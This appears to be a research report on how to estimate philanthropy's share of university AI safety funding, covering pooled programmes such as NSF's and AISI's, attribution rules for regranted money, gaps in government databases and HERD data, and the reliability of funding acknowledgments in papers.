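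A professor named Thomas had a grant to hire research engineers for work on "Seldonian" algorithms, machine learning methods that let users set limits on unwanted behaviour. In the Long-Term Future Fund's *December 2021* (2021) grant report, a fund manager worried that Thomas had very little experience of hiring or managing engineers. The manager and BERI both gave him some help with hiring.

Advice like this costs little and leaves almost no financial record, but larger services would distort a lab's accounts. Suppose BERI paid an engineer $120,000 a year to work full-time with the invented lab from the first section, which has $600,000 of direct costs. The lab's work would cost $720,000, but the university would record only $600,000. The funder's list would show a grant to BERI, probably without the lab's name.

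A paper may mention BERI without specifying what BERI provided. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), a survey of machine learning researchers, thanks BERI for "research support" and separately lists Open Philanthropy and the Long-Term Future Fund among its funders. A reader would count three supporters, even if one had helped fund another.

The dollar value of such services may understate how much a lab depends on them. If a university's rules make it hard to hire an engineer quickly, a larger university budget won't necessarily solve the problem. A lab could find services worth 5% of its resources harder to replace than a much larger cash grant.

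### Safe Learning-Enabled Systems

In some pooled programmes, philanthropic money reaches universities as a government award. The US National Science Foundation (NSF), Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures announced one in February 2023 to fund research on the safety of systems that use machine learning. NSF's call for proposals, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), listed $20 million in planned awards over two fiscal years, with up to $1.5 million for each project.

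The call doesn't give the partners' contributions, but Open Philanthropy's grant list shows a $5 million recommendation for NSF, a quarter of the planned total. NSF "will regrant the funds" to research projects.

When NSF announced $10.9 million for 11 university-led projects, it called the money its own investment and named its two partners, but didn't say how much they had paid. If NSF spread the partners' $5 million evenly over the planned $20 million, philanthropy paid about $2.7 million (25%) of this. If NSF spent all $5 million on these projects, philanthropy paid 46%. The published figures aren't enough to tell which estimate is closer.

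NSF made the source unusually easy to trace by requiring researchers to acknowledge the partners' support in their publications and supplying sample wording that names both Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. But the wording doesn't give their share of the funding, and a reader could easily mistake Open Philanthropy, which advises Good Ventures, for a separate source of money.

Routing the money through NSF may also have changed how much research it paid for. Open Philanthropy's usual grants to universities limit overhead, but the NSF programme set no special limit. A university could therefore receive more overhead from each donated dollar through NSF than through a direct grant, which would leave less for students and computing.

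### The Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, runs a larger pooled fund with many more backers, the Alignment Project. It launched in July 2025 with more than £15 million for research on making AI systems do what people intend. By the time AISI chose the first 60 projects, new partners had helped bring the total to £27 million, according to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*.

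The 15 named partners include public bodies in Britain, Canada and Australia, philanthropic funders such as Schmidt Sciences, and companies including Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. AISI gives an amount for only one of them, £5.6 million from OpenAI, so company money makes up at least 21% of the fund. The other £21.4 million could be nearly all public or nearly all philanthropic, so philanthropy's share of the fund could be anything from just above zero to just under 79%.

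There is no reason to think that the other 14 partners, which include a national research agency and a small charity, contributed equally to the £21.4 million, so the equal share of about £1.5 million may be far from what any one of them paid. AISI may also have contributed. Part of the total could be in-kind support instead of money, such as computing time from Amazon Web Services.

One of the Alignment Project's backers, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, is itself a pooled fund. If it paid for part of a Stanford project through the Alignment Project, a researcher trying to find the original donor would need a full breakdown of contributions to both funds, which neither has published.

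Several of the awards went to researchers at American universities, including the economists Dirk Bergemann at Yale and Stephen Morris at MIT, who are applying the theory of incentives to controlling AI. An American lab's award from the British government could therefore include money from American philanthropists, or from the company whose models the lab studies.

### The 2026 multi-agent call

In June 2026, Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) announced up to $10 million for research on what happens when many AI agents built by different organisations interact. Google DeepMind's partners are Schmidt Sciences, the Cooperative AI Foundation and ARIA, a British public research agency, with support from Google's philanthropic arm, Google.org. The announcement doesn't break down the $10 million by funder. If all five organisations reported the full amount, the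 total would appear to be up to $50 million.

Awards from the Cooperative AI Foundation's call, *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, may be easier to trace than those from the Alignment Project, because the call's backers don't necessarily contribute to every award. Its terms refer to the "specific party or parties" funding a project, and those parties can add their own conditions. Schmidt Sciences might therefore fund one lab's award entirely, and ARIA another's. Manifund had found no announced awardees by November 1, 2026, so nobody could yet check this.

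The payer would also affect how the university recorded the money. Schmidt Sciences typically makes awards as gifts and limits overhead to 10% of the total, so at least $900,000 of a $1 million award must go to direct costs. It pays large awards as a series of one-year gifts, and the later gifts depend on progress. Recording the full $1 million at the start would therefore count money the funder hadn't yet committed.

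Projects with several universities add another transfer. Schmidt Sciences prefers to pay the lead university, which then passes money to the others. If the lead received $1 million and sent $400,000 to a partner, their separate income records would total $1.4 million, counting the $400,000 twice. The same problem arises in any shared grant that one university distributes.

### Three rules for assigning an award

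Calculating funding shares requires a rule for which funders to credit when an award passes through an intermediary. A last-payer rule credits the organisation that paid the university. A first-payer rule credits the original source, or the largest one if there were several. A proportional split divides the award among the original sources according to how much each contributed.

Suppose a charity called Lantern gives a university lab $300,000. Lantern has a grant budget of $10 million, with $6 million from a wealthy donor, $3 million from a government ministry and $1 million from an AI company. The lab's only other outside money is $300,000 directly from the same donor's foundation and $300,000 from a public science agency.

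| Rule | Who gets credit for Lantern's $300,000 | Donor's share of the lab's $900,000 | Philanthropy's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last payer | Lantern: $300,000 | 33% | 67% |
| First payer | Donor: $300,000 | 67% | 67% |
| Proportional split | Donor: $180,000; ministry: $90,000; company: $30,000 | 53% | 53% |

The last-payer rule understates the lab's dependence on the donor because it treats Lantern as a separate source. The first-payer rule credits the donor with the ministry's and the company's money as well, so it overstates that dependence.

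The proportional split is usually the best rule for calculating funding shares, but it works only if the contributions are public, and it assumes that every award contains the same mix of money. That assumption may be reasonable for the NSF programme, where the proportional split would credit philanthropy with about a quarter of each award. The other two rules would credit government with everything, since NSF was both the last payer and the largest source. For FAR.AI's academic grants, the proportional and first-payer rules agree, because FAR.AI names only one source for the programme.

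The result for the Alignment Project can only be given as a range, from almost nothing to almost 79%. Analyzing the multi-agent call requires information on each award, because applying an average could credit a funder with a project it had declined to support.

The last-payer rule can also create false trends. In September 2026, Coefficient Giving passed its programme for people moving into AI safety careers to BlueDot Impact, along with a grant to support it. Under the rule, Coefficient Giving's support for these people would appear to fall and BlueDot's to rise, even if Coefficient Giving were still paying for every award. The rule is still useful for identifying who made the funding decision, since a researcher who wants a renewal now has to persuade BlueDot.

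### Does an independent regranter reduce dependence?

A regranter's independence can reduce the original donor's control over which projects get money, but it doesn't by itself reduce the need for the donor's money. If the donor stopped supporting Lantern, its budget would fall from $10 million to $4 million. The lab wouldn't necessarily lose the $180,000 that the proportional split assigns to the donor, because Lantern might protect its favourite labs and drop others. The lab could keep its whole $300,000 or lose all of it.

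FAR.AI selects the projects for its academic grants, but Open Philanthropy is the only funder listed for them on its page, so the choices seem more independent than the money. If Open Philanthropy stopped funding them, FAR.AI could keep supporting professors for a while with what remained of the $12 million. It would then need another donor to make new awards.

In *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, FAR.AI argues that it has become more resilient and that its varied funding protects its independence. Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — AI Safety Research and Field-building* reports that Open Philanthropy recommended $28,675,000 over three years for FAR.AI's research team and related work in September 2025. If this grant is part of the $30 million, as seems likely, one funder supplied most of the money, which makes the variety of funders less reassuring. The grant was also for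 FAR.AI's own expansion, so it may do little for outside professors.

A regranter's choices probably won't differ greatly from its donor's, because donors pick regranters whose judgement they trust. FAR.AI has considered only researchers nominated by experts with strong track records. Tramèr received money from both FAR.AI and Open Philanthropy, the original funder. One overlap among four grantees is weak evidence either way, but a professor outside these networks may have had little chance with either funder.

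Advisers also work across funders. FAR.AI and Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI both sit on a panel that gives the Survival and Flourishing Fund non-binding opinions on proposed grants. Advisers to Schmidt Sciences' safety programme include JueYan Zhang, who runs the Tactical Opportunities Fund, and Percy Liang, whose Stanford research Open Philanthropy has funded. This overlap isn't improper, since a small field has few people qualified to judge its proposals, but it means that several funders may reject the same professor for similar reasons.

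The case for independence is stronger for the NSF programme. NSF ran the peer review and made the decisions, while Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures could only observe and read the proposals and reviews. NSF also appears to have supplied most of the money. The donors still helped choose the subject, because the call describes the programme as building on the three partners' joint goals. The call excluded research on defending AI systems against attackers, so the project on malicious web pages described in the first section probably wouldn't have qualified, however highly the reviewers rated it.

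Whether the $5 million made universities more or less dependent on philanthropy depends on what NSF would have done without it. If NSF would have funded the same research anyway, the donation was easy to replace. If the donors persuaded NSF to spend $15 million on safety that would otherwise have gone to other computer science, their influence was greater than their 25% share of the money. The extra NSF funding would last only as long as NSF kept supporting the subject, and the call covered just two years.

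Intermediaries can also close while their funders are still willing to pay. The Meridian Institute, a nonprofit, originally administered the Frontier Model Forum's safety fund. Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Forum took over the fund's administration.

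## Government award databases

Calculating philanthropy's share of safety funding also requires counting government money, the largest source of research funding at American universities. A researcher who misses most government awards will overstate how much labs depend on foundations, even with a perfect list of foundation grants.

### What the databases contain

Science agencies usually publish more about an award than foundations do. The US National Science Foundation's online award search lists each grant's title, university, lead investigator, dates and amount, with an abstract that is typically a few paragraphs long. The investigator's name makes it easy to connect an award to a lab.

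When NSF pays a grant in stages, its award search shows the amount awarded so far, which may be less than the planned total. Universities that work together often hold separate awards with the same title, so three awards of $400,000 may be one $1.2 million project. Counting each award as a project would then overstate the number of projects, though the dollar total would be correct.

Britain's Gateway to Research covers grants from UK Research and Innovation, which oversees the national research councils. It also lists many doctoral students' projects, usually without an amount, because the councils pay for students through large training grants to universities. The European Union's CORDIS database covers EU research programmes and shows how much each university in a project receives, which avoids the double counting that shared grants can cause. It leaves out grants from national agencies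 such as the DFG, Germany's main research funder.

Canada's federal research councils publish their own listings. The natural sciences and engineering council lists annual instalments, so a five-year grant produces five entries. Adding a year of NSF awards to a year of these entries would mix the full value of multi-year grants with single-year payments and understate Canada's funding.

None of these databases covers a whole government. A search of NSF's awards alone, for example, would miss about 65% of the federal money that American universities spend on computer and information sciences research. Universities report their research spending every year in the Higher Education Research and Development (HERD) Survey to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), a statistics agency inside NSF. According to NCSES's *Federally financed higher education R&D expenditures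 at institutions in the standard form*, they spent $2.6 billion of federal money on the field in fiscal 2024, including $1.15 billion from the Defense Department and $910 million from NSF.

USAspending.gov, the US government's general spending database, covers defence contracts but excludes classified work, and its descriptions are often too short to show what a project is about. Gateway to Research omits defence contracts and the block grants that British universities can spend on research as they choose. No government database includes what universities pay from their own funds.

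### Searching for safety

Even with a complete database, a researcher would still have to decide which awards are for safety. Coefficient Giving does part of this classification by listing its grants by cause, but NSF mostly sorts computer science awards by technical subject, so researchers usually start with a keyword search to find the relevant ones.

"AI safety" is a poor keyword by itself. A professor who studies how a language model represents deception might call the work "interpretability", and one who proves that a neural network's output can't exceed some limit might call it "formal verification". Neither abstract needs to contain the word "safety". Broader terms bring in unrelated work, because "robustness" also describes crops and supply chains, "alignment" in genetics means matching DNA sequences, and "control" is a branch of engineering.

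Reading the abstracts rules out the crop research but leaves harder cases. University of Arkansas News' *DOE Funds U of A Research to Safeguard the AI Behind America's* (2026) reports an Energy Department award to the university to safeguard the AI that detects faults in the power grid. This is research on preventing harm from AI, although the AI needn't be especially advanced. UT News' *UT Holds No. 1 Ranking for Research Funded by National Science Foundation* (2026) describes an NSF-funded institute in Austin that tries to make AI models more accurate and dependable, with possible uses in drug development and diagnosis. A dependable model is safer in a hospital, but much of the institute's work may just be general work on improving machine learning. NSF's AI institutes typically receive about $4 million a year, so whether to count this one as safety research could affect the funding total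 more than the same decision on several ordinary grants.

The invented example below shows how much the choice of search terms can change the result. In the example, foundations give university safety labs $20 million a year, and each government award is worth $500,000 a year. Each search adds terms to the one above it.

| Search terms | Awards found | Relevant awards | Philanthropy's share, counting all results | Philanthropy's share, counting relevant awards |
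|---|---|---|---|---|
| "AI safety" | 20 | 16 | 67% | 71% |
| Add "AI alignment" and "interpretability" | 60 | 40 | 40% | 50% |
| Add "robustness" and "verification" | 240 | 80 | 14% | 33% |
| Add "trustworthy" and "security" | 800 | 100 | 5% | 29% |

The 5% figure for philanthropy's share is low mostly because it counts awards for unrelated research. Counting only relevant awards gives 29%, and the small drop from 33% suggests that the last search has found most of the relevant awards. The first search misses 84 of the 100 relevant awards and so makes philanthropy's share look more than twice as large as it is, even though its results have the highest proportion of relevant awards, at 80%.

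A language model can now sort 800 abstracts cheaply, but someone still has to check its work, including the awards it rejects. Suppose the model keeps 80 awards, all relevant, and rejects 720. A researcher reads a random 100 of the rejects and finds that 3 are relevant. The best estimate is that the model wrongly rejected about 22 awards, but the 95% confidence interval, which allows for chance in the sampling, runs from about 4 to 61. Philanthropy's share could therefore be from 22% to 32%. A larger sample would narrow that range, but the researcher would still have to decide whether the Austin institute belongs.

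Researchers have to use the same definition of AI safety research for philanthropic and government funders. Open Philanthropy listed MIT research on AI trends and a Berkeley training camp under AI, and searching a government database for "robustness" would probably miss similar projects. Counting everything a foundation files under AI, but only the government awards that match a technical keyword, would exaggerate philanthropy's share.

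### Who pays for university computer science

NCSES's *Higher Education Research and Development (HERD) Survey* (2025) avoids the keyword problem by covering whole fields. It includes every American university known to spend at least $150,000 a year on research, a total of 925 in fiscal 2024. The split for computer and information sciences comes from NCSES's *Higher education R&D expenditures at institutions in the standard form survey population*.

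| Source | Spending in fiscal 2024 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Federal government | $2,597 million | 65.7% |
| Universities' own funds | $857 million | 21.7% |
| Business | $188 million | 4.8% |
| Nonprofit organisations | $110 million | 2.8% |
| All other sources | $108 million | 2.7% |
| State and local government | $96 million | 2.4% |

NCSES had released its fiscal 2025 data by late November 2026, so anyone repeating the calculation should use the newer year. The totals may have changed noticeably. UT News reported that federally funded research in all fields at the University of Texas at Austin alone rose from nearly $700 million to nearly $850 million.

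The 2.8% leaves out some philanthropic money. NCSES tells universities to report gifts designated for research under "all other sources", which also includes money from other universities. The fiscal 2025 questionnaire, *Higher Education Research and Development Survey*, counts unrestricted gifts that arrive through a university's charitable foundation as the university's own funds. Treating all the nonprofit and "other" money as philanthropic gives 5.5%, and the true figure could be higher if donors also supplied much of what universities count as their own.

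Universities' own funds also include overhead that outside funders don't pay. Universities reported spending $30.2 billion of their own money on R&D across all fields, including $7.1 billion in unreimbursed overhead, according to NCSES's *Higher education R&D expenditures, by source of funds, R&D field*. In the first section's hypothetical lab, the $148,000 of overhead that the university covered because of Coefficient Giving's limit would therefore count as university money.

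The survey still undercounts what universities contribute. About 6% of them couldn't report startup packages for new professors or similar internal funding, and NCSES acknowledges that its totals miss research funded from general-purpose accounts. The missing costs could easily include professors' academic-year salaries.

### Why safety labs may differ from the average

Philanthropy could supply much more than 3% to 6% of a typical safety lab's money. The survey averages about $4 billion of research, most of it on other subjects, while safety funders choose labs because of what they study. For example, if nonprofits spent $40 million of their $110 million on safety labs whose total spending was $100 million, they would supply 40% of those labs' money but only 2.8% of the field's.

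Defence spending makes the average lab even less representative of a small group of doctoral students. The Defense Department paid for $393 million of research at the University of Texas at Austin in fiscal 2025, more than twice NSF's $182 million. According to UT News, the university's Applied Research Laboratories supply sonar for every US Navy submarine. Some of the defence money for computer science probably goes to similar organisations. But excluding all $1.15 billion of defence money for computer science would raise the nonprofit share only to 3.9%, so defence spending can't explain why a safety lab might get 40% from foundations.

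The baseline also varies by department. Nonprofits paid for about 20% of research in political science and government, nearly as much as the federal government did, and 16% of research in law. An AI governance researcher in either field could therefore rely heavily on foundations without being unusual. In electrical engineering, where some technical safety researchers work, nonprofits paid for 2.3%. Universities have to assign their departments to the survey's fields, and a research centre that spans computer science, philosophy and law may not fit neatly into any of them.

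HERD is more useful for checking other estimates. In fiscal 2024, nonprofits and "other" sources together paid for only $217 million of computer science research of every kind, so a claim that foundations paid for $300 million of safety research in American computer science departments that year would be hard to believe. Coefficient Giving's 2024 commitments to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding came to $168 million, more than HERD's whole nonprofit category for computer science. Commitments can cover several years and the periods don't match exactly, but the comparison is consistent with most of that money going outside American computer science departments.

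Even this check isn't exact, because HERD counts money twice when one university passes it to another. Universities reported receiving $6 billion this way in fiscal 2024, about 5% of all research spending in the survey.

### Public safety programmes in 2025 and 2026

Some governments now fund research that they describe as AI safety or security. The UK AI Security Institute makes its own grants in addition to running the pooled Alignment Project. AISI's *Grants* describes 20 projects in its first scheme, which aims to help society withstand AI failures and misuse in areas such as hospitals, financial markets and energy grids. Its Challenge Fund opened in March 2025 and offers £50,000 to £200,000 per project to universities and nonprofits in Britain and abroad. At the invented lab's rates, the largest award would pay for a postdoc and a doctoral student for a little over a year.

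AISI normally pays Challenge Fund grants monthly in arrears, once a project has met its milestones, so a lab needs other money to get started. The institute also looks for research that wouldn't happen without its funding. Successful applicants have therefore argued, in part, that nobody else would fund their work, but they had an incentive to say so. AISI is part of a government department, not UK Research and Innovation, so a search of Gateway to Research may miss these grants.

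Canada set up an AI safety institute in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years for all its work. Some of that money reaches university researchers through CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, and the research councils' listings may not include it. Canadian public money also goes into the Alignment Project, so adding the institute's full budget to the Alignment Project's would count some of it twice.

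In the United States, the closest equivalent is AI Forge, a DARPA and NSF programme on interpretability, control and robustness. DARPA's *AI Forge* presents the programme as national security research. In its request for information, DARPA proposed university-led projects worth $750,000 to $3 million or more, each lasting up to a year. The $1.5 million in the first section is therefore only a working figure, and an award could easily be half or twice that.

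Many more universities want this money than are likely to get it. DARPA received nearly 130 responses to its request and expected to make "several" awards at a time. *About AI Forge*, from GovSignals, the company that hosts the programme's online forum, listed 129 participating institutions and no active projects. GovSignals' *AI Forge Research Forum* reported that the first application cycle had closed and that dates for the next had not been announced. Five awards of $1.5 million would total $7.5 million, well below the $20 million that Manifund expects Schmidt Sciences to give to AI safety in 2026.

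AI Forge awards may also be hard to recognise as public money. Riverside Research, a nonprofit, runs the competition and pays universities through subcontracts. A federal database may therefore list Riverside Research but no university as the recipient, while a lab's own accounts may show income from a nonprofit, which a reader could mistake for philanthropy. HERD should still count these awards as federal funding, because NCSES asks universities to report the original source when they can.

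Company money could complicate things further. Eight leading AI companies attended the workshop that defined the programme's research challenges, and DARPA plans for companies, universities and government to "identify, fund, and manage" the projects together. DARPA hasn't said whether the companies will pay for any of them.

A new programme doesn't guarantee that public funding for safety research will grow. By late September 2026, NSF was more than $1 billion behind on its grants for the year, according to Quinn's *NSF Over Billion Behind on Grants; IES Says Will Give Funds* (2026). If AI Forge paid universities $7.5 million while NSF's awards for robustness and verification fell by $15 million, a count of dedicated safety programmes would show an increase, but total public funding would have fallen by $7.5 million. Philanthropy's share would then rise even if foundations gave the same amount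 as before.

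## Funding acknowledgments in research papers

Most research papers include a funding acknowledgment, a short statement naming who supported the work or its authors. Unlike a foundation's grant list or a government's award database, it can cover every type of funder. A professor with money from the National Science Foundation, a private foundation and a company should name all three. Counting the names across thousands of papers therefore seems like a quick way to compare philanthropy with other funders.

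But the statements almost never include amounts, and researchers who count them usually work from databases that have already lost some of the names.

### How an acknowledgment becomes data

To count an acknowledgment such as "We thank NSF and the Open Philanthropy Project for support", someone has to find it in the paper, pick out the two names, match each to an organisation, and decide what type of funder each organisation is.

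Research indexes do the first two steps on a large scale. Clarivate's Web of Science uses partly automated software to copy funders' names and grant numbers from papers. Its competitor Scopus also relies mainly on acknowledgments. Crossref, a nonprofit that registers papers' permanent identifiers, depends on publishers to send it funders' names, and many don't. On average, less than a quarter of journal articles in Crossref had funder information, according to *Leveraging the Global Research Infrastructure* (2025). OpenAlex, a free index, relied on Crossref's records until 2025 and then began searching the papers themselves. OpenAlex (2026) reports that it has extracted 27 million links to funders from papers' full text.

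Matching funder names is hard because the same funder can appear under several names. Crossref (2026) counted about 3 million different funder names in its records for 12.4 million works, many of them variants such as "NSF" and "National Science Foundation (NSF)". Dalsgaard, Silva and Ai (2026), in *Linking Global Science Funding to Research Publications*, tried to match 7.4 million different names from Web of Science to organisations. Their software converted the names to lower case, extracted abbreviations and grouped nearly identical names. It then compared each group with a reference list of organisations, looking first for an exact match, then for one name inside another, and then for the same abbreviation. The researchers checked the most common unmatched names by hand. If a name could refer to several organisations, they chose one in the same country as an author or, failing that,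 the one that papers mention most often.

A study of world science matched almost every funder name that appeared at least 1,000 times, but only 26% of those that appeared about ten times or fewer. The matched names account for 72% of all mentions, which is reasonable for a study of that scope. The result is much less useful for AI safety, where a lab might thank the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative or the Long-Term Future Fund, which few papers outside the field name.

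Even the field's biggest funder is hard to match. Acknowledgments may name the Open Philanthropy Project, Open Philanthropy, Good Ventures or Coefficient Giving, and these could easily appear as several unrelated funders in a general-purpose reference list.

Researchers also disagree about how to sort funders by type. *Open Science, Closed Models* (Trišović and Sivaloganathan, 2026) groups foundations with companies as "private" funders, citing Open Philanthropy as an example. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch, Ruas and colleagues, 2025) groups nonprofits with governments. An Open Philanthropy grant would therefore fall in the same category as Google's money in the first study and NSF's in the second.

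### How much the databases miss

Dalsgaard and colleagues also read the acknowledgments in a random sample of papers and compared them with what the indexes had recorded. They checked 250 papers for Web of Science and 100 each for OpenAlex and Dimensions, a commercial index.

| Index | Funders it found | Recorded funders that were correct | Papers with every funder found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web of Science | 73% | 96% | 54% |
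| OpenAlex | 64% | 95% | 42% |
| Dimensions | 60% | 86% | 48% |

The indexes often omit funders, though they rarely list incorrect ones. Each found at least one correct funder for 95% or more of the papers, which is enough to tell whether a paper had outside funding but not to work out philanthropy's share. If an index records NSF but misses the foundation listed after it, a paper with mixed funding will appear entirely publicly funded.

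These figures may slightly understate OpenAlex's performance, since they come from a September 2025 copy that predates most of its full-text searching. For OpenAlex and Dimensions, however, the researchers sampled only papers that already had at least one funder on record, which inflates the results for both indexes.

*Open funding metadata* examines 5,004 papers known to have received money from the Dutch Research Council. OpenAlex had funding information for 78.0% of them in February 2026, compared with 78.1% for Scopus, 81.1% for Dimensions and 83.1% for Web of Science. Each index therefore lacked funding information for roughly one in five of these papers, in some cases perhaps because the authors forgot to mention the council.

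Older tests found Web of Science's funding data more complete. Hopkins and colleagues (2016), in *Funding Data from Publication Acknowledgements*, coded the acknowledgments of 7,510 British cancer papers by hand and found that Web of Science had captured about 93% of the funding data. PubMed, the US government's medical index, identified fewer than half of the papers that acknowledged a funder. According to *Research Funding in the Middle East and North Africa* (2023), Álvarez-Bornstein, Morillo and Bordons found in 2017 that Web of Science had lost some funding information in 12% of articles. These studies measured slightly different things, so the figures don't show that Web of Science has got worse. Journal articles are also probably easier to index than the conference papers and preprints (papers posted online before peer review) that AI researchers mostly write.

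For a study of a few hundred papers, having a language model read the acknowledgments may now be better than using the indexes. Trišović and Sivaloganathan tested 11 models on 96 hand-labelled papers. The model they chose, OpenAI's GPT-5.1, scored between 0.84 and 0.93 out of 1 on details such as the funder's name and whether it was public or private. The score combines the share of correct answers that the model found with the share of its answers that were correct, and gives partial credit for similar names. But a model can't identify a funder that the authors didn't acknowledge.

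### What conferences require authors to disclose

How much authors leave out about their funding probably depends on where they publish. At NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, the *Funding Transparency Statement* requires authors with accepted papers to list all outside funding and support for the work during the 36 months before they submitted it, including staff, donated hardware and cloud computing. They must also disclose financial relationships outside the work that might seem to influence it, such as a part-time job at a company or a paid lecture for a charity.

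ICML, another leading machine learning conference, requires less detail. Its *Peer-review Ethics* requires the final version of a paper to include a brief statement of relevant conflicts of interest and sources of financial support. ICLR, the third major conference, requires authors to explain their use of AI for its 2027 meeting, but its guidelines mention sponsorship only as a possible topic for an optional ethics statement.

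FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing, seems to have backed away from requiring detailed funding disclosure. In 2022 it said it would introduce the requirement in 2023 (ACM FAccT, *funding sources disclosure*). Its author guide for the 2027 meeting lists acknowledgments and competing interests among the sections that authors "may include", and the only statement of this kind it requires is about generative AI (ACM FAccT, 2026).

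A lab with the same five funders all year could name all of them in a NeurIPS paper and none in an ICLR paper. If safety researchers started sending more of their work to NeurIPS, philanthropic funding would appear to grow even if foundations gave no more than before.

Under the NeurIPS rule, acknowledgments can also include a funder that has since left. A foundation that stopped paying in early 2024 could still belong in the acknowledgments of a paper submitted in 2026, because its support falls within the 36-month window.

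Anyone collecting papers automatically needs the final version of each one. When a conference hides authors' names from reviewers, authors normally add their acknowledgments only after acceptance. A program that downloads the submitted version will find no funders and may record the paper as unfunded.

### Who funded papers at ten AI conferences

Gnewuch and colleagues studied how much AI research is funded by companies and how often other researchers cite that research. They took 49,811 papers from Scopus, covering two leading conferences in each of five fields: general AI, machine learning, computer vision, language processing, and web search and information retrieval. The abstract gives a date range of 1998 to 2022, but the funding shares are for 2018 to 2022.

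To build a list of companies, the researchers followed citations two steps out from the 49,811 conference papers, in both directions, and collected 78,333 funder names. The resulting set of papers was much larger, which helped them catch companies such as OpenAI that publish much of their work outside the conferences. One person then reviewed the 4,206 names that appeared at least ten times, which accounted for 74% of all mentions, and identified 382 as companies. Merging variants such as "Amazon" and "AWS" reduced these to 216. Software then searched the rarer names for those 216 companies and found another 2,754 matches.

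Companies funded 4,801 of the papers, or about 10%. Another 25,190 papers, or 51%, had public or nonprofit funding, and the remaining 19,820 had no recorded funding. The company share was below 1% in 1998, then rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020 before falling to 9% in 2022. The researchers suggest companies were publishing more of their important work on their own websites or as preprints.

Company-funded papers had a median of 86 citations, compared with 44 for papers with public or nonprofit funding and 10 for those with no recorded funder. They also cited one another about 2 percentage points more than the average across funding types would predict, and tended to cite more recent work. Companies may well choose researchers who already attract attention, so these findings don't show that company money makes a paper better. The researchers report a correlation of 0.133 between funding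 type and citations and say it explains 13.3% of the variation. For an ordinary correlation, the share explained is the square, which is less than 2%.

The study was a reasonable way to measure company funding, but it is of little use for measuring philanthropy because its published totals combine public and nonprofit funding. The totals would be the same whether foundations had supported a tenth of the 25,190 papers in that group, which is 5% of all the papers, or half of them, which is 25%.

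The study's own acknowledgment lists a government funder, the Lower Saxony Ministry of Science and Culture, and a charitable foundation, the VW Foundation. The study's categories would put both in the same group, and software that searches for company names might misclassify the foundation as the carmaker.

The three totals also add up to 49,811, so each paper went into only one group. A paper that thanked both Google and NSF was presumably counted as company-funded, with its public money left out of the results. Trišović and Sivaloganathan put such papers in a separate category. Among 104,226 papers from 2018 to 2025 that cited an AI model, 36.8% had only public funders and 12.2% had both public and private funders, far more than the 2.6% that had only private ones. The other 48.3% had no identified funder, mostly because they had no funding statement.

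By those figures, at most about 15% of the papers named a foundation as a funder, and probably far fewer did, because companies made up most of the private category. But the papers come from every field of science that uses AI, so this limit doesn't apply to safety labs, which may depend on foundations much more.

Scopus may also undercount funded papers. If it missed funding for AI papers as often as it did for the Dutch ones, about 77% of the conference papers had funding, rather than the recorded 60%. Machine learning had the highest share of papers with no recorded funder, at 53%. That may reflect disclosure practices at ICLR and ICML as much as how researchers in the field pay for their work.

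The choice of conferences and dates is a bigger problem for a study of AI safety. The researchers' Scopus data lacked NeurIPS, so they used ICML instead. Their data also end in 2022, before the Alignment Project, NSF's programme with Open Philanthropy, and the recent growth in Coefficient Giving's grants.

Some of this would be fairly easy to fix. The researchers published their list of funder names, so someone could re-sort the 4,206 most common ones to separate foundations from governments. That would give a useful baseline for AI research as a whole, though it still wouldn't cover NeurIPS or the years after 2022.

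### One acknowledgment, name by name

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2024) describes technical problems that make AI hard to govern, such as checking what a company has used its chips for. Its 33 authors are from universities, nonprofits and companies, and its lead authors are from Stanford and Oxford. The paper's acknowledgment is unusually informative because it uses initials to link each funder to particular authors. It lists support for nine of the 33.

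| Author | Affiliation | Support named | Type of funder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anka Reuel | Stanford | Open Philanthropy; Stanford Interdisciplinary Graduate Fellowship | Philanthropy; university |
| David Bau | Northeastern | Open Philanthropy | Philanthropy |
| Paul-Andrei Bricman | Noema Research | Open Philanthropy | Philanthropy |
| Alex Pentland | Stanford | Gift from Project Liberty | Philanthropy |
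| Sanmi Koyejo | Stanford and Virtue AI | NSF (two awards); NIFA; Alfred P. Sloan Foundation; Google | Government; philanthropy; company |
| Lewis Hammond | Oxford and Cooperative AI Foundation | EPSRC studentship | Government |
| Yoshua Bengio | Mila and University of Montreal | CIFAR | Unclear |
| Rylan Schaeffer | Stanford | Stanford Data Science; OpenAI Superalignment grant | University; company |
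| Neel Guha | Stanford | Stanford Interdisciplinary Graduate Fellowship | University |

Three authors had Open Philanthropy's support, but only two of them, Reuel and Bau, were at universities. An index that recorded "Open Philanthropy" for the whole paper would lose that distinction and the link between Google and Koyejo. If the paper had appeared at one of Gnewuch and colleagues' ten conferences, it would presumably have counted as company-funded because two of its 33 authors had company money.

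Koyejo's line shows that an acknowledgment can list a researcher's general funding as well as money for the paper itself. NIFA, the research-funding agency of the US Department of Agriculture, is very unlikely to have made its award for a survey of AI governance. The award may have paid for some of Koyejo's time or for other work in his lab.

Some entries lead to other records. Readers can look up Koyejo's NSF award numbers in NSF's database, which gives the amounts. Hammond's studentship is from Britain's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, and the studentship's reference number may lead to an entry in Gateway to Research. The word "gift" next to Project Liberty, an initiative of the American businessman Frank McCourt, suggests that the money may be in a university's fundraising records. Open Philanthropy's entry has no number or title, so the reader has to guess which grant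 it refers to.

*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a survey of machine learning researchers, acknowledges its Open Philanthropy grant by title, "Oxford University – Research on the Global Politics of AI", which makes the grant easy to look for on the funder's list. The acknowledgment doesn't link funders to authors, though, so a reader can't tell whether the grant paid one person or the whole team.

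CIFAR and the Stanford fellowship are harder to classify. CIFAR distributes some Canadian public money, but the acknowledgment doesn't show where Bengio's support originally came from. A university fellowship may come from tuition income or a donor's endowment, so some of the money credited to Stanford could come from a donation made decades ago.

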